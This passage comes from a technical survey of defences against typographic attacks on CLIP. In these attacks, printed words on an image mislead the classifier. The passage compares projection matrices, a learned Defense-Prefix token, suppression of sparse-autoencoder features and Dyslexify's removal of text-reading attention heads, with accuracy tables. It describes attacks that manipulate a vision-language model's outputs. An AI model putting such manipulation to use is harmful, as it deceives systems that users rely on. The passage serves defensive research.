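The two matrices do very different things to the same embeddings. The table gives the results on ImageNet for strings that are real words, except that the attacked pictures in the second row carry words and random strings alike:

| Test | Unmodified CLIP | Forget to spell | Learn to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.72% | 50.37% | 0.19% |
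| Accuracy with a printed string | 33.04% | 40.62% | 0.13% |
| Matching a picture with a printed word to its clean original | 89.97% | 97.84% | 1.21% |
| Matching an image of a word to the word as text | 76.27% | 1.39% | 91.89% |

The "learn to spell" model reads better than CLIP but loses almost all ability to recognise objects. The "forget to spell" model loses almost all ability to read, yet a printed string still lowers its accuracy by ten points, compared with 24 for unmodified CLIP. Some of that remaining drop may occur because the letters cover part of the picture, not because the model reads them.

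As a defence on ImageNet, the matrix offers a poor trade-off. It raises accuracy by 7.6 points on pictures with added text but lowers it by 6.4 points on pictures without it, so overall accuracy falls unless at least about 46% of the pictures carry added text. The drop in clean accuracy also far exceeds a limit of one point. Removing half the dimensions probably causes most of that drop, but the choice of training losses contributes. A version with no repelling loss scored 51.52% on clean pictures and 41.39% on pictures with added text, both higher than the final version. However, it retained more of the ability to read, which Materzyńska and colleagues wanted to remove for its own sake.

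The results look much better on the Disentangling photographs, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% (from 89 to 139 of the 180 pictures). The matrix was trained only on computer-printed strings, so the directions it discards must include some for handwritten labels on real objects. But the photographs show only 20 different objects, so a classifier that has become worse at telling similar classes apart, such as ImageNet's dozens of dog breeds, can still do well on them.

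The loss in clean accuracy is even larger on datasets other than ImageNet. When Azuma and Matsui tested the published matrix on ten datasets, average clean accuracy fell from 61.55% to 49.50%, and accuracy on pictures of food fell from 84.14% to 55.01%. The matrix was fitted to ImageNet pictures and class names, so it may well have removed directions that matter little for ImageNet but help distinguish one dish from another.

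Text and object information may also not separate cleanly in CLIP's embedding. In *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguished the two without any training by comparing an image's embedding with that of its mirror image, in which words become illegible. They argue that any entry of the embedding may mix both kinds of information. Setting the entries associated with text to zero gave an average accuracy of 45.97% over 13 attacked datasets, against 54.38% with a softer filter that combined the two embeddings. This result applies to the projection only by analogy, because they removed single entries rather than trained directions.

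The "learn to spell" matrix supports the idea that writing takes up a fairly compact part of the space. On IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from photographs, the 64-dimensional version picked the right word from 1,000 candidates 64.56% of the time, compared with 69.43% for the full 512-dimensional embedding. Traces of the writing are probably spread beyond those 64 directions, though. If they weren't, a defence could drop the 64 and keep the other 448, but "forget to spell" did best with only 256.

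Materzyńska and colleagues also used an image generator to examine the embeddings. The program starts from a random picture and repeatedly changes it to bring its CLIP embedding as close as possible to the prompt's. With unmodified CLIP, the prompt "peas" produces pictures that contain both green peas and letters from the word. The researchers generated 1,000 images from real words and 1,000 from random strings, then used a text-recognition program to search them for legible letters from the prompt. The detection rates for the two matrices differed by 54.92 percentage points. Images made with "forget to spell" still contained some letters and many text-like textures, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out text altogether.

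### How a change to the text alone can help

The user applies $W$ to both the image and the text embeddings. It may seem that the image side does the real work, since the misleading word is in the image. For classification, though, the same effect is available by changing only the text. The similarity after projection is

$$\cos(Wx, Ww_i) = \frac{(Wx)\cdot(Ww_i)}{\lVert Wx\rVert\,\lVert Ww_i\rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert Wx\rVert}\; x\cdot\frac{W^{T}Ww_i}{\lVert Ww_i\rVert}$$

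where $x$ is the image embedding and $w_i$ the embedding of class $i$. The factor $1/\lVert Wx\rVert$ is the same for every class, so it cannot change which class comes first. The ranking is the one we would get by keeping the image embedding as it was and replacing each $w_i$ with the vector on the right.

In the three-number example, this changes the iPod description from (0, 0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1, 0). The image embedding is still (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the third and largest number represents the written word. But both class descriptions now have 0 in the third place, so the word no longer adds to either score, and the apple wins by 0.6 to 0. A classifier doesn't have to remove the writing from the image embedding as long as none of the class descriptions include it.

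Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, showed that this works for a different kind of misleading cue. One of their test datasets was Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds, often against backgrounds that don't suit them. CLIP's text embedding for each kind of bird leaned towards one kind of background, so they removed the background directions from the text embeddings and left the images unchanged. The method needs prompts that describe the backgrounds and pairs of prompts that differ only in background, but no training images. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 68.8%, while average accuracy stayed at about 84%.

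The method depends on choosing the right directions. Chuang and colleagues also tested a simpler version, without the paired prompts, on a dataset of faces where the model had to recognise blond hair without relying on gender. With a ResNet-50, this version lowered accuracy on the hardest group from 75.9% to 61.4%, while the version with paired prompts raised it to 82.2%.

### Defense-Prefix

Azuma and Matsui also change only the text, but they learn the change through training. Before the text encoder processes a sentence, CLIP looks up a vector for each word in a fixed table. Their method, Defense-Prefix, adds an entry for one new token to that table. The user places the new token directly before the class name, for example between "a photo of a" and "dog". The idea comes from image generation, where researchers train a token so that placing it before "dog" refers to one particular dog.

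The new vector is the only thing that training changes. Azuma and Matsui took pictures from ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and made a copy of each with a wrong class name printed on it. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{DP}}(y \mid \bar{x}) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean picture, $\bar{x}$ the attacked copy and $y$ the true class. CLIP's probabilities are $p$ with the ordinary descriptions and $p_{\text{DP}}$ with the token added. The first term, the defence loss, is small when the model gives the depicted object a high probability despite the printed word. The second, the identity loss, penalises changes that the token causes in the model's answers on clean pictures. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree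 and grows as they differ. Azuma and Matsui set $\lambda$ to 3 and trained for ten passes through the data on one graphics processor.

The token comes before every name on the list, including the wrong one. The embedding of "a photo of a mouse" is normally close to pictures of mice and also to pictures of the word "mouse". Adding the token should keep it close to the animal but move it further from the word. Azuma and Matsui repeated the image-generation test, and their samples fit this account. Ordinary prompts such as "peas" and "corn" produced pictures of both the vegetable and its name. With the token, the pictures still showed the vegetable, but the letters were nonsense, apparently because spelling the word correctly no longer brought the picture closer to the prompt. These are only a few examples, without a count like the one Materzyńska and colleagues made.

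### Results and ablations

The token made ViT-B/32 considerably more robust while lowering its average clean accuracy only slightly. Over ten datasets, clean accuracy fell from 61.55% to 60.91%, while accuracy on the same datasets with printed words rose from 34.59% to 44.20%. At these averages, the token improves overall accuracy once more than about 6% of the pictures carry attack text. Accuracy on the three collections of attack photographs rose from 46.82% to 64.52%.

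Both averages hide differences between datasets. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.64 points on average, but three of the ten datasets lost more: 3.9 points on textures, 2.5 on flowers and 1.3 on cars. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, perhaps because the token was trained on ImageNet pictures. On the attacked satellite pictures of EuroSAT, accuracy doubled to 9.65%, which is still no better than guessing.

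The average for photographs weights the three collections equally, although RTA-100 has almost six times as many pictures as Disentangling. Accuracy rose by 28.7 points on Disentangling, 13.6 on the PAINT photographs and 10.8 on RTA-100. If we count every photograph equally, accuracy rises from about 47% to 60%, a gain of 13 points instead of 18. On RTA-100, the largest and most varied collection, the defended model still misclassified 42% of the pictures.

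Azuma and Matsui also tested where the token should go:

| Position of the token | Clean accuracy | Printed words | Attack photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token (unmodified CLIP) | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Beginning of the sentence | 60.50% | 44.13% | 63.11% |
| Directly before the class name | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |
| End of the sentence | 61.09% | 37.82% | 55.69% |

They conclude that the token works best directly before the class name. That position beats the beginning of the sentence by only 0.07 points on printed words and 1.4 on photographs, which could easily be chance. The end of the sentence is clearly worse, probably because each token in CLIP's text encoder receives information only from earlier tokens. A token placed after the class name therefore can't change how the encoder processes the name, as a token before it can, and can influence only the summary of the whole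 sentence.

Removing the identity loss lowered clean accuracy to 55.43% and accuracy on textures from 40.64% to 30.80%. Without that loss, the token evidently distorts the meaning of the names it precedes. The exact value of $\lambda$ mattered little between 2 and 4, where clean accuracy varied by at most one point and accuracy on photographs by at most two. A value of 4 gave slightly better results than the published setting of 3 on all three measures.

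Training with the identity loss alone should have changed nothing, and it had little effect on results for clean pictures and printed words. But accuracy on the photographs rose from 46.82% to 51.16%, although nothing in the training rewarded robustness. A gain of four points on these small collections can therefore occur without any defence, so smaller differences between methods may not reflect better protection. The full gain of 17.7 points is much larger.

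One token also worked better than several. Using two tokens lowered all three scores slightly. With three tokens, clean accuracy dropped to 47.30% and accuracy on printed words to 34.23%, no better than without a defence. Azuma and Matsui don't explain the drop, but three vectors can express everything that one can, so the problem is probably in training them.

A single learned word can also protect against attacks that make small pixel changes. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024), adding one to the prompt raised accuracy by 13% and robustness to these attacks by 8.5% on average, compared with hand-written prompts.

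### Object detection

A defence on the text side can carry over to other systems that compare images with class names. Azuma and Matsui trained a token on CLIP's original RN50x4 image encoder and used it unchanged in RegionCLIP, a detector that proposes rectangular image regions and compares each with the text embeddings of the categories. RegionCLIP's image encoder started as RN50x4 and was trained further.

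For the attack, they printed a word inside the box around each object in two standard datasets, COCO and LVIS. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right:

| Dataset and source of the boxes | Clean, without and with token | Attacked, without and with token |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, true boxes | 65.5 and 65.6 | 25.0 and 41.0 |
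| LVIS, true boxes | 50.2 and 49.9 | 31.9 and 38.1 |
| COCO, proposed boxes | 29.6 and 29.6 | 11.0 and 14.4 |
| LVIS, proposed boxes | 11.1 and 11.3 | 5.17 and 6.25 |

The token had almost no effect on clean pictures, although the image encoder differed from CLIP's. On COCO, it recovered 16 of the 40.5 points lost to the attack when the detector was given the true boxes, but only 3.4 of 18.6 points when the detector had to find the boxes itself, as it does in ordinary use.

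### Where the additions stop working

The Defense-Prefix token goes before a class name, which suits a fixed list of categories. A search query such as "two people arguing outside a shop" has no obvious place for the token, and Azuma and Matsui tested only class names. The token also does not help systems that compare images with each other, because the image embedding is still affected by the written word. The projection can help there, since the user can apply it to both images.

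Each addition is specific to one model. The token is a vector in one text encoder's vocabulary, so Azuma and Matsui had to train separate tokens for ViT-B/32 and RN50x4. The projection is likewise fitted to one model's embedding space. Training either takes little compute compared with training CLIP, but it requires labelled pictures and gradients. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, also criticise Defense-Prefix as uninterpretable, because the learned vector does not show how it works.

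In return, the user can restore the original CLIP, including its ability to read, by leaving out the token or the matrix. Stored image embeddings also remain valid. After PAINT, a company would have to run its whole archive through the new encoder, whereas with Defense-Prefix it only has to compute new embeddings for the class descriptions. By the algebra above, the same is true of classification with the projection.

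Neither addition protects a typical LVLM, which passes patch tokens from the image encoder to a language model. The learned token is inserted into the text given to CLIP's text encoder, and the matrix is applied to CLIP's final image embedding, but a typical LVLM uses neither the text encoder nor that embedding. A defence for these models has to work inside the image encoder or on the image itself.

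## Suppressing text features found by sparse autoencoders (2024–2025)

A defence inside the image encoder requires finding the components that carry information about written words. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, made this search possible by splitting CLIP's image embedding into the contributions of individual attention heads and describing each head in words. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, searched for smaller units, directions within one layer, and suppressed 495 of them to defend against typographic attacks.

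### Splitting the image embedding

The final class token is a sum of contributions, and the last linear layer turns a sum of vectors into the sum of the transformed vectors. The image embedding $M(I)$ of an image $I$ is therefore a sum as well:

$$M(I) = P z_0^{0} + \sum_{l} P a^{l} + \sum_{l} P m^{l}$$

Here $P$ is the matrix of the last linear layer and $z_0^{0}$ the starting value of the class token. The attention heads of layer $l$ together add $a^{l}$ to the class token, and the layer's MLP adds $m^{l}$. The attention part can be split further by head $h$ and input token $i$:

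$$P a^{l} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

The vector $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that the head gives it when updating the class token, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's learned matrix. Summing $c_{i,l,h}$ over all tokens gives one head's contribution, and summing it over all layers and heads gives one patch's contribution. For an image of an apple with a note on it, a researcher can calculate how much of the similarity to "iPod" comes from the patches that show the note, and through which heads.

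Gandelsman and colleagues measured how much each part matters by mean ablation, which replaces the part's contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation images. Ablating all the MLPs at once lowered the zero-shot accuracy of ViT-L/14 only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. Most of the embedding therefore comes directly from the 64 heads in those four layers, and earlier layers matter mainly through their effect on later ones.

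Each head's contribution lies in the space that images and texts share, so a sentence can describe it. The researchers generated 3,498 sentences with ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the sentence whose direction in this space accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats the search. For one head in ViT-L/14, the top five sentences all had the form "A photo with the letter V", and the researchers labelled it "Letters". Other heads specialised in colours, counting or places, though many had no clear role.

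The removal experiment targeted background cues rather than text. It used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on mismatched backgrounds, and ablated the attention heads whose descriptions were about locations. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so about 15 of the 25 points depended on choosing the right heads. The gains were smaller for ViT-B/16 (45.6% to 57.5%) and ViT-H/14 (37.2% to 43.3%), but the results show that removing a few components can reduce CLIP's reliance on a misleading cue without any training.

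### What a sparse autoencoder does

An attention head that responds to letters may also do something else, which is lost if the head is removed. Similarly, each token in ViT-B/32 is made up of 768 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is used to find directions that each have a single meaning. The method assumes that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, but that only a few are present in any one input.

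The autoencoder is a small network trained on the tokens of a finished model. Its encoder calculates an activation $f_j$ for each of a large number of features, and its decoder tries to rebuild the token $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x = \underbrace{\sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b}_{\hat{x}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $n_j$, which has length one, is the direction of feature $j$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are constant vectors, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Whatever the features fail to capture is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$. Training minimises

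$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j |f_j(x)|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises every active feature, so most activations are zero. A common alternative, the top-k autoencoder, drops this penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Both versions can be trained without labels.

In an invented example, the token for the apple with the note might be 5 times an "apple" direction, plus 3 times "red", plus 4 times "handwriting", plus a small error. Suppressing the handwriting feature means subtracting 4 times its direction and leaving the rest unchanged.

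Joseph and colleagues used ImageNet pictures to train autoencoders on every layer of ViT-B/32, with 49,152 features each, or 64 per dimension. CLIP fits the sparsity assumption less well than language models do. Its patch tokens each activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for tokens in GPT-2.

To see what each feature does, the researchers set one at a time to a very high value and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. One feature moved all the probability to "dragon". In the last layer, only 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) had an effect above the chosen threshold. The sample, about a quarter of all the features, could still steer CLIP toward about 550 of the 5,000 concepts, compared with only about 50 for a quarter of the original neurons.

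Suppressing sparse autoencoder features did not always work better than suppressing whole attention heads. On Waterbirds, suppressing background features raised accuracy on the hardest group only from 22.43% to 24.61% when overall accuracy also had to improve. When the other groups could lose up to four points, accuracy on the hardest group rose to 36.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gandelsman and colleagues because the models and prompts differ, but backgrounds seem hard to isolate in a few features. Text may be easier to isolate because it looks much the same wherever it appears.

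### Choosing the text features

For the defence against typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues used only the last layer. They took the ImageNet-100 pictures and a copy of each with printed text, and compared the average activation of every feature on the two sets. They selected the features

$$F = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[f_j] + \tau \,\}$$

where the two averages are over the pictures with and without text, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Both sets show the same objects, so a large difference has to come from the text.

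This rule favours features that respond to writing in general. If the printed words vary between pictures, a feature that responds to sharks in any form (drawn, photographed or written) rises only on the few pictures that say "shark", so its average barely changes. Goh and colleagues found neurons of this kind in an earlier CLIP model. Missing such features matters because, by the last layer, part of a word's meaning may have reached the same features that represent the real object, and suppressing the features for lettering would leave that part in place.

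The researchers then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above $\lambda$ with a feature already in the set. They chose $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ by testing different thresholds on validation data. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is about 0.036, so 0.2 is more than five standard deviations from zero. The final set had 495 features, about 1% of the total. The paper doesn't report how many the second step added.

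The defence edits the last layer's output, which then passes through only a normalisation step and the final linear layer. It is therefore closely related to the projection by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, which also edits the finished representation. The projection removes the same directions from every embedding, whereas the autoencoder subtracts a direction only in proportion to its feature's activation. On a picture without writing, most of the 495 features should be near zero, so the token should barely change.

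Consistent with this, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the one-point limit and far less than the drop with the projection. Part of the remaining loss may come from ordinary pictures that contain useful text, such as labels on bottles.

### Results alone and with Defense-Prefix

Joseph and colleagues compared their method with Defense-Prefix, which puts a learned token before the class name, and also used the two together. Combining them is simple because their method changes only the image side of CLIP and Defense-Prefix changes only the text side. The last row of the table gives a calculated score for the combination, not a measured one. The calculation assumes that each method corrects the same share of the errors left by the other as it does of CLIP's original errors, and that neither makes a correct answer wrong.

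| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Autoencoder | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |
| Both, if their corrections were independent (calculated) | 78% | 70% | 92% |

The paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance rests on weak evidence. The autoencoder alone beats Defense-Prefix only on the PAINT photographs, by one point, or about one picture out of 110. It is one point behind on RTA-100 and four behind on Disentangling. These results suggest that the two methods perform about equally well on PAINT and RTA-100, and that Defense-Prefix may be somewhat better on Disentangling.

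Combining the two methods improves on the better single method only on Disentangling, where it gains five points, or about nine of the 171 photographs. It may not help on the other two sets because both methods correct the same pictures.

This overlap is expected because completely removing the written word from either the image embedding or the class descriptions is enough to stop the attack. The gain on Disentangling therefore suggests that each method removes only part of the word there, and that the second removes some of what the first leaves.

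Another possible explanation for the remaining errors on RTA-100 and the PAINT photographs is that many have nothing to do with the writing. If CLIP cannot recognise a small or unusual object even without the tag, no defence against text will help. The text confusion rate would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only accuracy. It also doesn't report accuracy on clean images for the combination that reached 88%, so any loss there is unknown.

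Joseph and colleagues' results don't match those of Azuma and Matsui, who also tested ViT-B/32. Even with their token, Azuma and Matsui measured about 58% accuracy on RTA-100, below the 66% that Joseph and colleagues report for undefended CLIP. On the PAINT photographs, the token gained 13.6 points in Azuma and Matsui's test but only 3 in the later one. Different prompts, lists of possible answers or trained weights could explain this, since "ViT-B/32" specifies only the network's design. The gains within each paper's table are more informative than a comparison between the tables.

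There is little independent evidence. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* left the method out of its experiments, citing the availability of code, although Joseph and colleagues say they released theirs. Based on the published figures, it suggests that suppressing autoencoder features without first identifying the responsible heads performs at best about as well as Defense-Prefix. That is a lot to conclude from one model and one layer. Joseph and colleagues also tested suppression on hair colour in portraits, where it worked best in the middle and later layers rather than the very last, but their paper does not compare layers for typographic attacks.

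### The cost of an imperfect reconstruction

There are two ways to suppress a feature. One replaces the token with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, minus the unwanted features. The other subtracts them from the original token:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in F^*} f_j(x)\, n_j$$

Here $F^*$ is the widened set. The first way discards the reconstruction error, including any detail about the object that the autoencoder failed to capture, so it can lower accuracy even if no feature is suppressed. The second keeps the error, so an image in which none of the chosen features is active passes through unchanged. However, any information about the writing in the error also passes through, so the imperfect reconstruction reduces robustness instead of clean accuracy.

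Joseph and colleagues include the error term in their formula but don't say which method they used. Their control experiments suggest it was the second. In layer 9, suppressing the chosen features raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.81% to 70.19%, while suppressing random features left it at exactly 68.81%. Replacing the original tokens with a reconstruction would almost certainly have changed at least a few answers.

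How much the first way would cost depends on the autoencoder. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a software toolkit from largely the same group, inserted reconstructions into ViT-B/32 without suppressing anything and measured the classification loss. The results for the last layer were:

| What the model receives | Variance explained | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | – | 6.762 |
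| ReLU autoencoder, all tokens | 98.4% | 6.765 |
| ReLU autoencoder, class token only | 65% | 6.785 |
| Top-k autoencoder (k = 64), class token only | 84% | 6.758 |
| Zeros | – | about 6.908 |

A model that gives 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of 6.908, the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is only about 0.15 above the original loss. The second ReLU autoencoder lost roughly a sixth of that gap. The top-k version slightly improved on the original loss, perhaps because it removed noise. But the calculation probably left out CLIP's logit scale, because the original loss is so close to that of guessing. In that case, the loss mainly compares the right class with the average class instead of the highest-scoring wrong class, and a small improvement does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

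Using more features per token reduces the error but also some of the sparsity that makes features easy to interpret. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), increasing the number of features per token ($k$) from 64 to 256 reduced the unexplained variance from 13.8% to 2.4%. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that CLIP performs worse at high levels of sparsity. Reconstructions from few features can also improve accuracy. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), using 10 or 50 features per class gave higher accuracy than unmodified CLIP on satellite pictures and textures. However, the features came from each dataset's own training images, so the model had information about the task that zero-shot CLIP lacks.

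An autoencoder also fits only the version of the model it was trained on. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained one on CLIP's image representations, and it left 22% of the variance unexplained. After ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, the autoencoder's squared error rose to 128% of the variance, worse than always predicting the average. Averaging the old and new weights, as PAINT does, reduced this to 65%, still about three times the original error. Combining PAINT with feature suppression would probably require training a new autoencoder on the patched model and selecting the text features again.

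## Removing the attention heads that read text (2025)

Dyslexify switches off whole attention heads instead of single features, so it needs no autoencoder or other training. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) first described the method, and a revised version of the paper with larger gains appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *Dyslexify*. The method searches for a circuit, meaning a set of attention heads that together read text, and stops those heads from writing to the class token. The researchers applied it to five OpenCLIP vision transformers (ViT-B, L, H, G and bigG, in order of size).

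### Where the written word enters the class token

Hufe and colleagues trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer to find the depth at which CLIP reads text. One probe predicted the object in the picture, and the other predicted the word printed on it. The pictures came from ImageNet-100-Typo, a copy of ImageNet-100 with a randomly chosen wrong class name printed at a random place on each picture.

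The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. In all five models, the word probe did badly in the early layers and then improved abruptly in the second half of the network. The patch tokens contain the letters from the start, so the abrupt rise suggests that a few later components bring the word to the class token, while information about the object arrives through many layers. If so, removing those components could keep the word out of the class token with little loss of object recognition accuracy.

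The attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, while the MLPs tended to lower it. The increase from attention is unsurprising, since only attention moves information between tokens. The MLPs may lower accuracy by discarding information or by rearranging it so that a linear probe can no longer recover it.

Hufe and colleagues also counted how many principal components (directions of greatest variation) accounted for 95% of the variance of the class token in ViT-B. The number mostly rose after attention and fell after the MLPs, which supports the first explanation. However, it rose after the MLPs in layers 9 and 11 and fell after the attention in layer 11. Because of the probe results, the researchers looked for the circuit only among the attention heads.

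### How much of its attention a head gives to text

When a head updates the class token, it gives each patch a weight. Hufe and colleagues measured what share of this weight falls on patches with text, and call this the typographic attention score. For head $i$ in layer $\ell$, it is

$$T_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A^{*}_{i,\ell}(x)_t}{\sum_{t} A^{*}_{i,\ell}(x)_t}$$

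Here $D$ is a set of images and $A^{*}_{i,\ell}(x)_t$ is the weight that the head gives to patch $t$ of image $x$ when it updates the class token. The formula leaves out the weight that the class token gives to itself. For example, if a head gives 0.5 to the class token, 0.4 to patches with text and 0.1 to other patches, its score on that image is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. (The August 2025 version of the paper prints the formula without the sums that normalise it, but the scores it reports, which lie between 0 and 1, require them.)

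Calculating the score requires knowing which patches contain text. The researchers therefore took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing from the website Unsplash and added text at the bottom centre of each, so that the same patches counted as text every time. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.214, or about 3/14, which suggests that they counted the bottom three of ViT-B's 14 rows of patches as text.

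In ViT-B, the average score was 0.269, close to the value for evenly spread attention. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored about three times the average. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers with these heads, and the researchers found a similar pattern in the four larger models.

The score can be high for heads that don't read text. The text is always at the bottom of the picture, so a head that always attends there would score highly. So would a head that gives 99% of its weight to the class token and the remaining 1% to text, although it copies almost nothing from the text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* also objects that the score shows where a head attends but not what it copies from there, and that searching by attention weights becomes noisier in deeper models. Dyslexify uses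 the score only to decide which heads to try first, so a misleading score matters less than if the score alone determined which heads to remove.

### What the heads do when there is no text

Hufe and colleagues examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when an image has no writing, this head appears to put the spare weight on the class token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Its total weight on the patches was higher for ImageNet-100-Typo, where the words are at random positions, than for the original pictures. This makes it unlikely that the head merely attends to the bottom of the image.

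On the original pictures, the total weight formed two separate groups, one low and one high. The researchers inspected the high group by eye and found watermarks, copyright notices and other incidental text, so the head responds to writing that they had not added for the experiment.

They then used the total weight alone to tell pictures with a printed word from the originals. A randomly chosen picture with a printed word had a higher weight than a randomly chosen original 88.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of the errors must come from originals with watermarks, which the test counts as free of text. A linear classifier trained for the task separated the two sets perfectly, but it classified many originals with real writing as free of text. It had evidently learned the look of the added words, whereas the attention head responds to writing more generally.

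### Shifting the attention away from the patches

High scores and steep probe curves don't prove that these heads cause the wrong answers. To test this, Hufe and colleagues changed the weights of the heads in the circuit by hand while leaving the image and all other heads alone. For each head, they set the weight on the class token to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights on the patches to fill the rest:

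$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\,\alpha,\;\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*} \rVert}\,\right]$$

The first entry is the weight on the class token, and $\lVert A^{*} \rVert$ is the sum of the original weights on the patches. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the head in the earlier example would give 0.9 to the class token, 0.08 to patches with text and 0.02 to the others. With $\alpha$ at 1, it would give no weight to the patches.

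The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on ImageNet-100-Typo. As $\alpha$ rose, the probability of the printed word fell and that of the depicted object increased. Since only $\alpha$ changed, the heads must carry at least part of the written word to the class token. The test doesn't show that they carry *only* writing, and removing a head that also helped to recognise objects would harm that recognition.

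### Choosing which heads to remove

Dyslexify therefore checks accuracy before it removes a head. The search needs two sets of labelled images, one clean and one with printed words, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Rank all the heads in the model by their typographic attention score.
2. Take the next head on the list and switch it off together with those already chosen.
3. If this doesn't improve accuracy on the attacked images, switch the head back on and skip it.
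4. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by $\varepsilon$, which the researchers set to one percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision about a head. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy on clean images and 50% on attacked ones. Switching off the first head gives 79.9% and 55%, so that head stays off. Switching off the second changes nothing on the attacked images, so the search leaves it on, although switching it off might have helped in combination with a later head. Switching off the third raises attacked accuracy to 58% but lowers clean accuracy to 78.9%. The total drop in clean accuracy now exceeds the budget, so the search leaves the third head on and ends.

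Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero, while letting it continue to update the patch tokens. A head in the circuit can therefore still spread information about a word among the patches, and a later head outside the circuit may copy that information into the class token.

The original search went down the ranking without skipping any heads and stopped when the next one would have exceeded the budget, which removed 59 heads from ViT-bigG. The revised search removed only 26 and gave almost the same accuracy, with 72.9% instead of 72.6% on RTA-100 and 68.3% both times on Disentangling. Removing more than half of the heads in the earlier circuit thus did little or nothing for robustness.

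For ViT-L, the circuit grew from 13 heads to 29, perhaps because skipping unhelpful heads left more of the budget for others. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 71.0% on RTA-100 but fell from 65.0% to 60.6% on Disentangling. The undefended models' scores also differ slightly between the two versions, so something besides the search may have changed too.

### Results for the five models

The revised search removed between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-100-Typo before and after:

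| Model | Heads removed | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.36% → 75.00% | 46.94% → 66.84% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.76% → 79.52% | 51.90% → 72.22% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.74% → 83.40% | 54.08% → 75.34% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.24% → 82.58% | 46.70% → 68.76% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.06% → 84.72% | 61.90% → 78.64% |

All five models stayed within the one-point limit on lost accuracy for clean images, and ViT-B improved slightly. ViT-G had the largest gain on attacked images, 22.06 points, which Hufe and colleagues highlight in their ICLR abstract. It also lost the most accuracy on clean images, 0.66 points. On these figures, the defence still raises ViT-G's overall accuracy if more than about 3% of images contain attack text.

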